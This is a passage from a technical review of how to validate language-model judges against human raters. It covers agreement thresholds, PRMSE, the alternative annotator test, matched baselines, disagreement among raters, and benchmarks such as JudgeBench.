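The more consistent judge was further from the human scores on every measure. Random error in the human ratings cannot explain the judges' low correlations with them, because the scores of any two people correlated at 0.967 on average. This is unusually high for open-ended answers, perhaps because many answers were plainly good or bad. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531, so agreement between the judges also did not reliably indicate agreement with people.

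Tiwari tested only two small, older judges, on answers all written by a tiny model from the GPT-2 family. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how well current models judge current chatbots. Whatever the model, though, a judge can be perfectly consistent and still useless, for example if it gives every answer 70 out of 100.

Testing whether a judge gives the same verdict when two answers swap places is more informative than repeating the same prompt. If the judge picks a different winner after the swap, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. Salinas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between how often a judge reversed its verdict and how well it agreed with people, among the 400 configurations in the last round of their search. Researchers can therefore use reversals to discard bad configurations before collecting any human ratings. Reversals cannot identify the best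 of the rest, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never reverses its verdict, even when people prefer the shorter one.

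## Rating panels: comparing a grader with one more human

A search finds the best of the available configurations, but even that one may not be good enough to use. A common standard is that a grader should do about as well as one more human rater would. Applying this standard requires several people's ratings of the same items and a comparison that treats the grader and the human rater alike.

### Thresholds for essay marking

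Testing companies faced this problem before language models became judges, because they wanted programs to mark essays that people would otherwise mark. Their usual measure is *quadratically weighted kappa* (QWK), a version of Cohen's kappa in which a disagreement counts by the square of its size. For machine scores M and human scores H,

QWK = 1 − (mean of (M − H)²) / [Var(M) + Var(H) + (mean of M − mean of H)²]

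Williamson, Xi and Breyer published a set of thresholds in 2012. According to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, these became common practice:

- QWK or correlation between machine and human of at least 0.70
- machine-human agreement less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans, a shortfall known as *degradation*
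- a mean machine score within 0.15 standard deviations of the mean human score

A machine that just meets the first threshold accounts for about half the variance in the human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. The second threshold compares the machine's agreement with a human to the agreement between two humans. If two human markers agree at 0.85, a machine at 0.72 passes the first threshold but fails the second.

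Whether a machine meets either threshold depends heavily on how good the human markers are. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, using 10,000 simulated responses whose true scores they knew. One simulated machine correlated at about 0.91 with the true scores. Its correlation was 0.69 with the average of two poor raters, who correlated with each other at 0.40, and 0.86 with the average of two good raters, who correlated at 0.80. Attenuation predicts these values, but a company using the 0.70 threshold would have rejected the machine if it had used the poor raters and accepted it if it had used the good ones.

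Degradation also varied. The machine's correlation with the raters exceeded the correlation between raters by about 0.30 when the raters were poor and 0.05 when they were good. Loukina and colleagues then tested 25 simulated machines against different pairs of raters, as separate studies would, and ranked them by degradation. Some nearly perfect machines ranked below mediocre ones. The ranking was correct when every machine was tested against the same pair. The thresholds are therefore most misleading when people compare results from different datasets.

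### Predicting the error-free score

Researchers in educational testing developed another measure, the *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE), to deal with this. It compares the machine with T, the average score that a response would get from an unlimited number of raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean of (M − T)²) / Var(T)

PRMSE is 1 if the machine predicts T perfectly and 0 if it does no better than giving every response the average score. Nobody can observe T, but if the raters' errors are random and independent of the machine's, two subtractions are enough:

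mean of (M − T)² = mean of (M − H)² − σ²

Var(T) = Var(H) − σ²

Here σ² is the error variance of a single rating. It equals half the mean squared difference between two ratings of the same response, so estimating it requires two human scores for at least some responses.

Suppose that single ratings have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.4 is error, and that the machine's mean squared difference from them is 0.52. Its mean squared difference from T is then 0.12, and its PRMSE is 1 − 0.12/0.6 = 0.80. A second human rater would have a PRMSE of 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 0.33. The machine therefore predicts the average rating that raters would give much better than a second rater would.

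PRMSE also falls when the machine is too lenient or spreads its scores too widely:

PRMSE = ρ² − (s − ρ)² − δ²

where ρ is the machine's correlation with T, s is the standard deviation of its scores divided by that of T, and δ is the difference in means, in standard deviations of T. The first term is the squared correlation after correction for rater error. The other two are penalties that a correlation leaves out.

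Casabianca and colleagues applied PRMSE to an English test for schoolchildren. On a question that asked pupils to describe a picture, two human ratings correlated at 0.82 and the machine had a PRMSE of 0.986. A second human rater would have had about 0.79 by the same formula. But PRMSE had no accepted threshold, so they worsened the machine's scores on this question to see how much the pupils' final results would change.

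The estimate can be fragile because it depends on σ², and only 568 of the 11,532 pupils had the two human scores needed to calculate it. Casabianca and colleagues also mention an item with a PRMSE of 0.25 but a QWK of 0.86. Under the formulas above, a single set of scores and ratings cannot produce both values, so they probably come from different samples or from scores rounded differently.

More recently, *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) used PRMSE to evaluate generative AI that marks school work, and compared the result with the PRMSE of a second human rater.

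### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with one more human into a statistical test for language models. It needs at least three human raters and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining raters, and how closely the left-out rater matches them.
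3. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out rater, and ρ_human, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test the null hypothesis that ρ_judge ≤ ρ_human − ε.
5. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

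Suppose an expert is closer to the other raters on 25 of 100 items, the judge is closer on 15, and they tie on 60. Then ρ_human is 0.85 and ρ_judge is 0.75. The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.063, which is slightly too large to show that the true difference is below the allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.06). With the same proportions on 200 items, the judge would beat this expert (p = 0.01), even though the expert was closer to the other raters more often. A judge that passes is therefore good enough given its price, but may well be worse than the people it replaces. The allowance is also largest for experts, whose ratings are usually the most trustworthy.

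Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. Adding four examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on features involving colour but struggled with those involving shape, such as asymmetry.

Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by their ρ_judge averaged over the raters. On most datasets this ranks judges much as accuracy or correlation does, but on SummEval the order was nearly reversed. The small model Mistral-v3 had the highest average, 0.62, but a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings, while GPT-4o had an average of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to an imbalance in the ratings. A judge can do well on this measure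 by often giving the most common score, so anyone who uses it to choose a configuration should also check the correlation.

The test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating. The null hypothesis is that

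α_mixed + 0.1 × (1 − α_human) ≤ α_human

where α_human is Krippendorff's alpha for the three people and α_mixed is alpha after the replacement. If people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel may lose up to 0.04.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 95 when they counted a pass with any of up to five prompting methods, though some of the extra passes may be luck, since each judge had several attempts. The task mattered most, as all the judges passed on restaurant reviews but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people had an alpha of 0.90 and the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

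The allowed loss grows as people disagree more, so the test becomes too easy to pass when they hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### The second step of Judge's Verdict

Of the 54 models in the Judge's Verdict test, 36 passed the correlation threshold of 0.80 and 27 also passed the second step. For that step, Han and colleagues calculated each model's kappa with each expert separately and took the average. They converted it to

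z = (κ_judge − mean κ between humans) / (standard deviation of κ between humans)

The hypothesis is that the judge would not stand out in a group of human raters. Han and colleagues classed the 23 models with z between −1 and 1 as "human-like". They called another four models, with z above 1, "super-consistent", and these also passed.

This is a cut-off, not a significance test. The standard deviation is calculated from only three values, one for each pair of experts. A panel whose pairs agreed less evenly would have a larger standard deviation, so more models would pass. The number that pass also depends on the cut-off chosen; 18 models would pass at 0.5 and 33 at 1.96.

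A stricter test of the same data is whether a model's kappa reaches the average kappa between two experts, which was 0.801. Only five of the 54 models reached it. The comparison is fair because every kappa measures agreement between two individual raters. Models that passed the less strict test had kappas as low as 0.753.

Han and colleagues do not decide whether the super-consistent models are more reliable than people or merely miss subtleties that people disagree about. The models' lead is tiny in any case, and the highest kappa was 0.813.

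### Disputed items

An average over all items can hide large differences between easy and disputed ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, sorted items by how much people agreed on them. One of their datasets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Five people had labelled each item. These are the alphas among the people, and between their majority label and that of Claude 3 Sonnet over 20 runs:

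| Items | Share of items | Among people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge appears to match people overall, but it seems far better than they are on disputed items and clearly worse on items where everyone agrees. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of summaries and in comparisons of chatbots. They conclude that noisy labels make judges falsely appear to match the human majority.

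In simulations, even random labels can look good on disputed items. If two people disagree about an item, their agreement on it is zero. A random third label will match one of them or neither, so its agreement with them can't be lower than their agreement with each other.

However, the comparison in their table is unfair to the judge in the top category. People have an alpha of 1.00 there only because the researchers selected the items on which all five people agreed. A sixth person would sometimes have disagreed with all five. The judge disagreed with them on 11% of these items, and we would need a new person's answers to know whether that is a lot.

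### A matched baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, built this kind of comparison for judges of software. They reanalysed three sets of ratings, each with the judge that had done best in the original study:

- 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, with three raters each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to a program, with six raters each, on a scale from 0 to 4. The judge was GPT-4.
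- 124 pieces of Java code that nine students rated for readability from 1 to 5. The judge was Mistral Large.

The pooled label was the median rating. In the usual *raw comparison*, researchers calculate one alpha between the judge and the pooled label and another among the individual raters, then compare the two. This favours the judge, because the median is less noisy than a single rating. He and colleagues therefore added a *matched human baseline*. They paired each rater's ratings with the median of the other raters' and calculated one alpha from all the pairs.

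| Ratings | Judge and pooled label | Among people | Matched human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
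| Commit messages: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judge scores higher than people on the last two rows in the raw comparison, but lower on all nine against the matched baseline. He and colleagues also treated the judge as an additional rater, calculating its alpha with each person separately and averaging the results, which avoids pooling. People again led on all nine, and the lead was statistically clear on all but readability.

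He and colleagues then looked at disputed commit messages. These were the half whose six ratings, for how well the message explained the reason for a change, differed by two points or more. GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63 on these messages, compared with 0.40 among the raters. Most of this gap came from the pooled label, since the matched baseline was 0.57. GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not significant, and it shrank to 0.03 when three of the raters determined which messages were disputed and the other three supplied the baseline.

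The matched baseline did not remove the judge's lead on the content of Java summaries. On the 23 summaries that received three different ratings, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.45 and the baseline was 0.02. With three raters, the baseline compares each person with the median of just two others, which is still noisy. A second problem is that these summaries were selected because the people disagreed, regardless of the judge's rating. If three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5, they differ from the median of the other two by 3, 0 and 3 points, while a judge that gives 3 matches the pooled label exactly.

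To measure this effect, He and colleagues treated one of the three human ratings as the judge's. They used the other two to determine which summaries were disputed and to supply both the baseline and the pooled label. They repeated this for each of the three ratings and averaged the results. The human "judge" led by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python summaries. Each rating took a turn as the judge's, so leads this large cannot reflect a real difference in rating quality. Selecting disputed items can therefore create a lead of this size on its own.

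GPT-4-turbo's original lead of 0.43 isn't directly comparable with 0.48 because it comes from a different selection of summaries. On the same summaries and against the same two ratings as the human, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python. So if anything, it did worse than an ordinary rater on disputed summaries.

Selecting messages on which the raters agree also distorts the comparison. On commit messages that all six raters scored the same, human alpha was 1.00 by definition. When He and colleagues let five raters choose the unanimous messages and tested the sixth, alpha fell to 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly below both figures, so it does fall short on clear cases, but by less than appears in the usual table.

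### Newer models on the same ratings

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. None beat the original judge on more than four of the nine sets of ratings. They were better at assessing whether a commit message described what had changed, with alphas of 0.45 to 0.54 against GPT-4's 0.41, but much worse at assessing the conciseness of Java summaries, with alphas of −0.01 to 0.24 against GPT-4-turbo's 0.45.

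The newer models were at a disadvantage because they used the older judges' prompts, and the older judges had been chosen using these same ratings. The experiment shows that replacing an old judge with a newer model without retuning can lower agreement with people, but not how well the newer models would do with their own prompts.

Two methods that combine several verdicts from GPT-5.4-mini brought no consistent gain either. One of them, CodeVisionary, did well on readability, with an alpha of 0.52 compared with 0.40 for the matched baseline. Its lead was significant in a check that scored the judge and the held-out person against the same eight ratings, though people agreed less about readability than about anything else in the study.

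### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Separate results for clear and disputed items make it awkward to rank many judges. He and colleagues therefore propose a single score, *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA), which gives more weight to items on which people agree. For each item i, it uses three average distances:

- Cᵢ, between pairs of human ratings
- Dᵢ, between the judge's rating and the human ratings
- Rᵢ, between the human ratings and a random scorer that draws from the overall distribution of human ratings

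The weight and the score are

wᵢ = Rᵢ − Cᵢ, or 0 if that is negative

HCA = Σwᵢ(Rᵢ − Dᵢ) / Σwᵢ(Rᵢ − Cᵢ)

A judge no closer to people than the random scorer gets 0, and one as close as they are to each other gets 1. He and colleagues give an example with three items, in which the random scorer chooses each score from 1 to 5 equally often and the judge rates the first two items 4:

| Human ratings | C | R | Weight | D |
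|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | – |

HCA = [2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1] / [2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67] = 0.60

The third item drops out because people disagree with each other on it more than a random scorer would disagree with them. In the real data, the disputed half of the commit messages had only 17% of the weight in the scores for explaining why a change was made.

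Despite its name, HCA can exceed 1. On the second item, the judge is closer to the three people than they are to one another, simply because it chose the majority rating. He and colleagues warn that a score above 1 does not necessarily mean better judgement. The weights, however, lower the score. They are largest where people happened to agree, which overstates human agreement, so a new human rater would probably score below 1 on clear items. An HCA slightly under 1 is therefore weak evidence that a judge is worse than a person.

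Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest HCA for the content of Java summaries, at 0.59, narrowly ahead of GPT-4-turbo at 0.57. All three newer models scored below zero on the summaries' conciseness. The readability ratings could hardly separate the judges, because people's ratings were only slightly closer to one another than to the random scorer's. The scores ranged from 0.61 for a small Mistral model to 1.13 for CodeVisionary, and many of the confidence intervals overlapped.

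### When the panel is wrong

All these methods use other people's ratings as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge in their test always returns the majority verdict, or the mean for numerical ratings, even where most raters are wrong. Raters may also differ because several ratings are reasonable, and the tests do not distinguish this from error.

Omar and colleagues could check their test against correct answers on one dataset, in which people had labelled small photographs of animals and vehicles. Individual raters were right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when raters are nearly always right, but little evidence that it works on tasks where most raters are wrong. Omar and colleagues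 say that bias shared by people and the judge limits every test that relies on human ratings.

In the SummEval ratings, Narayanan found that one crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, depending on which quality they were rating. The three experts' average correlated with the crowdworkers' average at 0.07 or less. A test of agreement with the crowdworkers would therefore reject the experts while accepting another crowdworker.

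Narayanan also tried six sizes of one model as the judge, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, below the 0.76 correlation between one expert and the other two. The correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 for every size. The study does not establish which panel was right, but someone with only the crowdworkers' ratings would have had almost no reason to prefer the largest model to the smallest.

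## Simulations and re-rated data: items with several reasonable ratings

The theory of attenuation treats differences between raters as random error, but people can also differ because an item has more than one reasonable rating. Suppose that someone posts a plan online, another user replies "Genius. What would we do without you?", and raters must mark the reply as toxic or not toxic. They might disagree for several reasons:

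- **Careless error:** a rater misses the sarcasm or clicks the wrong button.
- **Ambiguity:** the raters can't see whether the two users are friends who often tease each other.
- **Vagueness:** the instructions don't explain whether "toxic" includes mild mockery.
- **Principled disagreement:** the raters know the context and the definition, but differ about when mockery becomes disrespectful.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity from vagueness and notes that either can leave an item without a single correct answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this condition *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

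Adding raters averages out careless errors but doesn't remove the other three causes. Asking the same people again helps identify careless errors, since a rater who clicked the wrong button will probably correct the mistake. But a rater who finds both answers reasonable may also switch. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to ask which answers the rater finds reasonable.

### Forced choice and response sets

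Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, in which each rater picks one option. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. Suppose that two panels of 100 people rate the sarcastic reply, and that everyone in the second panel who finds both answers reasonable picks "not toxic" when forced to choose:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 30 | 30 |
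| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 70 | 30 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 40 |
| Forced choice: "toxic" | 30 | 30 |
| Forced choice: "not toxic" | 70 | 70 |
| "Toxic" is in the response set | 30 | 70 |

The two panels' forced choices are identical, but 30 people in the first and 70 in the second consider "toxic" a reasonable rating. A website that removes comments when at least half of raters consider that rating reasonable would keep the reply based on the first panel's ratings but remove it based on the second's.

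More raters would not reveal the difference. The share of people who choose "toxic" is

forced choice = (share who accept only "toxic") + f × (share who accept both)

where f is the probability that someone who accepts both picks "toxic". Forced choice gives only the left-hand side, and many combinations on the right produce the same value. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that raters have one option for each possible response set. Adding a "both are reasonable" option, with an instruction to use it in such cases, would fully specify this task. That is harder on a five-point scale, which has 31 possible response sets.

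### Agreement measures that rank judges differently

Suppose the second panel is the reference for choosing between two judges, each of which rates the reply 100 times. Judge A gives the same response sets as the second panel, but picks "toxic" whenever it accepts both answers and has to choose one. Judge B gives the same response sets and forced choices as the first panel.

One way to compare them is to treat the forced choices as a *label distribution*, here 30% "toxic" and 70% "not toxic", instead of reducing them to a majority vote. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures the difference between two distributions p and q:

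JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Another way is to work out how often each option appears in people's response sets and in the judge's, then take the mean squared difference. For both measures, 0 is perfect agreement:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent choice matches the panel's majority | No | Yes |
| JSD between forced choices | 0.08 | 0 |
| Mean squared difference between response sets | 0 | 0.08 |
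| Same decision as the panel on removing the reply | Yes | No |

Both forced-choice measures rank judge B higher, although judge A accepts the same answers and makes the same decision as the panel. This is a *rank inversion*, in which two agreement measures rank the same judges in opposite orders.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that two measures can produce an inversion unless one is a monotone transformation of the other, meaning that better agreement on an item by one measure is always better agreement by the other. They prove this by taking an item on which different judges score better on the two measures, then considering a test made up entirely of such items. The theorem therefore shows that inversions are possible, but not how common they are.

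Two error measures can rank judges differently when averaged over items, even if one always increases with the other on a single item. For example, if one judge has errors of 0 and 0.3 on two items and another has errors of 0.2 on both, the first has the lower mean absolute error (0.15 versus 0.20) but the higher mean squared error (0.045 versus 0.040).

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a survey of 24 recent papers on LLM judges. It found that the choice of agreement measure was linked to the rating scale and to how researchers handled ties, invalid outputs and refusals to answer.

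### Toxicity ratings

To see whether inversions occur in real data, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The tasks included rating toxicity, rating the relevance and factual accuracy of summaries, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each judge received two prompts, one asking for the best option (a forced choice) and the other for every option that could reasonably apply (a response set). They then compared the judges that different agreement measures would select. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

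The toxicity task used online comments from the Civil Comments collection. A judge's performance was its *decision consistency*, the share of comments on which it agreed with people about whether to filter the comment out. Guerdan and colleagues report that the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth by the usual forced-choice measure. In a slightly earlier analysis with eight models, the best judge was Mistral Small, which ranked seventh by forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced choice, although its decision consistency was 30% worse than Mistral Small's.

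However, nobody had asked the human raters for response sets. The researchers reconstructed them by assuming that a fixed share β of the people who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. If p is the share who chose "toxic", then

share who accept "toxic" = p + β(1 − p)

For the sarcastic reply, p is 0.3. If β is 0.2, the share who accept "toxic" is 44%, so a website with a threshold of 50% would keep the reply. If β is 0.3, the share is 51%, and the website would remove it.

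The first version of the study, which compared five judges, shows how strongly the result depends on this assumption. These are the decision consistencies of two of them, with a threshold of one half:

| Assumed β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The usual measure selects Claude Sonnet 3.5 in every row, because forced choices don't depend on β. This choice is right for β up to 0.2 but poor from 0.3. Mistral Small's own answers don't depend on β either, so its rise from 0.06 to 1.00 implies that changing β reversed the supposed human decision on 94% of the comments.

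Guerdan and colleagues consider β values of at least 0.3 plausible because the two judges that matched human ratings best had values of 0.32 and 0.44 when they answered both prompts. The other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11. These figures are good evidence that judges differ in how they choose between reasonable answers, but weak evidence of how people would choose. The later analysis also deliberately sampled comments with low agreement between raters, so inversions are probably less common among ordinary comments.

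The reconstruction has two other weaknesses. It assumes that some people who chose "not toxic" would accept "toxic" but ignores the reverse, so it can only make comments look more toxic. It also groups "hard to say" with "not toxic", although someone who found a comment hard to judge seems more likely to accept both answers.

A company can avoid guessing β by collecting both a forced choice and a response set from the same people. Guerdan and colleagues estimate that about 100 such pairs are enough to reconstruct the response sets reasonably well. The reconstruction assumes that people who pick a given option have similar response sets for every item. If a company has only forced choices, it can test a range of values for β and check whether the same judge ranks first each time. If it can't do that, the researchers recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence, which did better than majority-vote measures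 in their tests but cannot recover the missing response sets.

### Simulated raters and judges

Guerdan and colleagues simulated 100 items and 50 judges, so they knew the response sets and could vary one cause of disagreement at a time. They gave each item a random distribution of human response sets, then created the judges by adding different amounts of random noise to it. They also varied how often people and judges picked the option that mattered for filtering, such as "toxic", when they found several options reasonable. The most extreme raters picked it about twice or half as often as chance.

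All the agreement measures selected about equally good judges when the task was fully specified or when people and judges leaned the same way. Measures based on majority votes often selected poor judges when people and judges leaned in opposite directions. Several judges could tie for the highest agreement while differing in how well they filtered items, so even a perfect agreement score did not identify the best judge.

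Moving from one rating per item to three improved selection more than changing the agreement measure or removing the effects of forced choice. With a single rating per item, the filtering decision differed from the whole simulated population's decision on 30% of items. When the task was fully specified, one rating per item worked as well as three on an underspecified task. But the researchers warn that even three ratings capture too little of the variation in people's response sets for good selection, whatever the measure.

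Careless errors mattered less than forced choice. Even when raters had a 30% chance of giving a response set other than their considered one, the ranking of judges by response sets changed little. Majority-vote measures were less stable, especially when the errors favoured the same option as the raters' forced choices. Errors that favoured one option also distorted estimates of how common toxicity was, so ratings that are good enough for choosing a judge can still be too poor for measuring a chatbot's toxicity.

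These results depend on the simulation's assumptions that only people made errors and that the judges' departures from human ratings were random and unrelated to those errors. The simulation therefore excluded shared errors, which the theory of agreement identifies as the most dangerous kind for selection. The researchers show mathematically that, for the mean squared difference between response sets, rater errors can reverse the order of two judges only if they move the human ratings towards the worse judge's. Lenient raters would do this if the worse judge were also lenient. The simulation is reassuring about wrong clicks and lapses of attention, but much less so about misconceptions that people and judges share.

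Real judges are also less stable than the simulated ones. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores varied from run to run and were almost arbitrary in the worst cases, so part of what looks like a judge's response set could be noise.

The mathematical model also assumes that, among raters with the same response set, the forced choice does not depend on who the rater is. This would be false if, for example, moderators who found both answers reasonable usually chose "toxic" and ordinary users usually chose "not toxic". A β estimated from one group could then give the wrong response sets for the other.

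### Single labels and label distributions

Many evaluators treat disagreement as a fault in the rating process, so they add context, tighten the definitions and have an expert settle the remaining cases until each item has one label. The best argument for this approach is that many decisions have to be consistent. A website must either remove the sarcastic reply or keep it, and users can understand and challenge a written rule such as "remove mockery aimed at a person, but not mockery of an idea". Ambiguity and vagueness are also often easy to reduce. Showing raters the earlier conversation may settle whether the two users are joking, and no statistical method can supply that information afterwards.

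In the simulations, fully specified tasks needed a third as many ratings to select evaluator settings equally well, which supports giving raters better instructions. The simulations don't show that discussion or adjudication makes labels more accurate. The experts who rated news summaries for SummEval agreed more closely after seeing one another's scores, but they may have been either correcting mistakes or conforming.

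*Rating, Judges and Fairness* objects to pressing raters to agree. It comes from work on Rasch models, which estimate the quality of performances from ratings while allowing for differences between raters. Raters who know that agreement is desirable also consider what the others will say, so their ratings are no longer independent. The analysis then makes the scores look highly reliable, even though much of the consistency comes from the pressure to agree. The paper describes an alternative in which raters share a point of view but judge independently. This allows detailed guidelines and training, but not rewarding raters for matching their colleagues.

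Other researchers, sometimes called *perspectivists*, treat disagreement as information and want to keep the distribution of ratings. They have a strong case when the disagreement is principled. Suppose 100 people rate the sarcastic reply, and 20 of them belong to a group that often receives this kind of mockery. Sixteen of those 20 call it toxic, compared with 14 of the other 80. The majority label is "not toxic" by 70 to 30, although four-fifths of the people most affected disagree. Clearer guidelines could make everyone give the same answer, but only by adopting one side's view of what counts as toxic.

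A distribution for the whole panel would also hide this, because it contains only the figures 30% and 70%. The evaluator must also record who gave each rating and decide whose judgement the grader should reproduce. The scores of SummEval's experts and crowdworkers were almost unrelated, so pooling them would have produced a label that represented neither group.

The judge's distribution of scores is also useful. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it gives one. If it gives 40% to a score of 3, 35% to 4 and 25% to 5, its most likely score is 3 but its mean is 3.85. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the mean consistently worked better than using the most likely score. The mean therefore helps even when an evaluator wants a single score for each item, but this finding is not evidence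 that the model's uncertainty resembles disagreement among people.

The main practical objection to keeping distributions is that they need many careful ratings. With five raters, the observed share who choose "toxic" can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, and one wrong click looks the same as a minority opinion. Response sets provide more information per person. They may be quicker for yes-or-no questions, because raters don't have to choose between two answers they find reasonable, but they probably take longer when there are many options.

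Evaluators should improve the guidelines first, because disagreement caused by a missing sentence of context is not worth preserving. Guerdan and colleagues accept this, but argue that refining guidelines can rarely remove all indeterminacy from qualities such as helpfulness. Adjudication is riskier because it can erase the evidence of disagreement. An evaluator who needs single labels can still keep the original independent ratings and check whether the choice of judge changes under a different threshold or a different group of raters. If the people targeted by the sarcastic reply would select one judge and everyone else another, the website's owners have to decide whose standard applies, because no agreement measure can determine which judge to use.

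## Tests with known answers: where agreement and correctness separate

Some items have a correct verdict regardless of what raters think, such as a program that passes or fails its tests, or a multiple-choice question with an answer key. With these items, researchers can measure whether the judge and the human raters are correct, as well as whether they agree. Researchers can also change one feature that should make no difference, such as how confident an answer sounds, and see whether the ratings change. Both kinds of experiment can reveal errors that the judge shares with the human raters, which measures of agreement don't show.

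### Pairs with one better answer

LLMBar, a test from 2023, contains 419 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. Researchers still use it, for example in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built a harder test of whether judges can recognise factual and logical correctness:

1. Take difficult questions with known answers or automatic tests, covering college subjects, logic puzzles, mathematics and programming.
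2. Have one strong model, GPT-4o, answer each question several times.
3. Grade the answers automatically, and drop any that failed only because of their format.
4. Keep the questions with both right and wrong answers, and pair a right one with a wrong one.

The same model wrote both answers in each of the 350 pairs, so differences in style give a judge little help. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. In 2024, GPT-4o was right on 56.6% of pairs with their better prompt. A judge that guessed at random in each order would score 25% under this rule, although Tan and colleagues describe such results as only slightly better than guessing.

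The test is also unusually hard for a model judging its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the first set but 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its answers.

Recent judges do far better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models in spring 2026 on JudgeBench and on 2,391 human comparisons from MT-Bench, the set of chatbot questions described earlier. These are some of the results:

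| Judge | Kappa with people (MT-Bench) | Correct verdicts (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 86.8% |

These JudgeBench scores use one verdict per pair, an easier rule than the original, which partly explains why GPT-4o gained ten points. The best judges now score so close to 100% that the test can hardly separate them.

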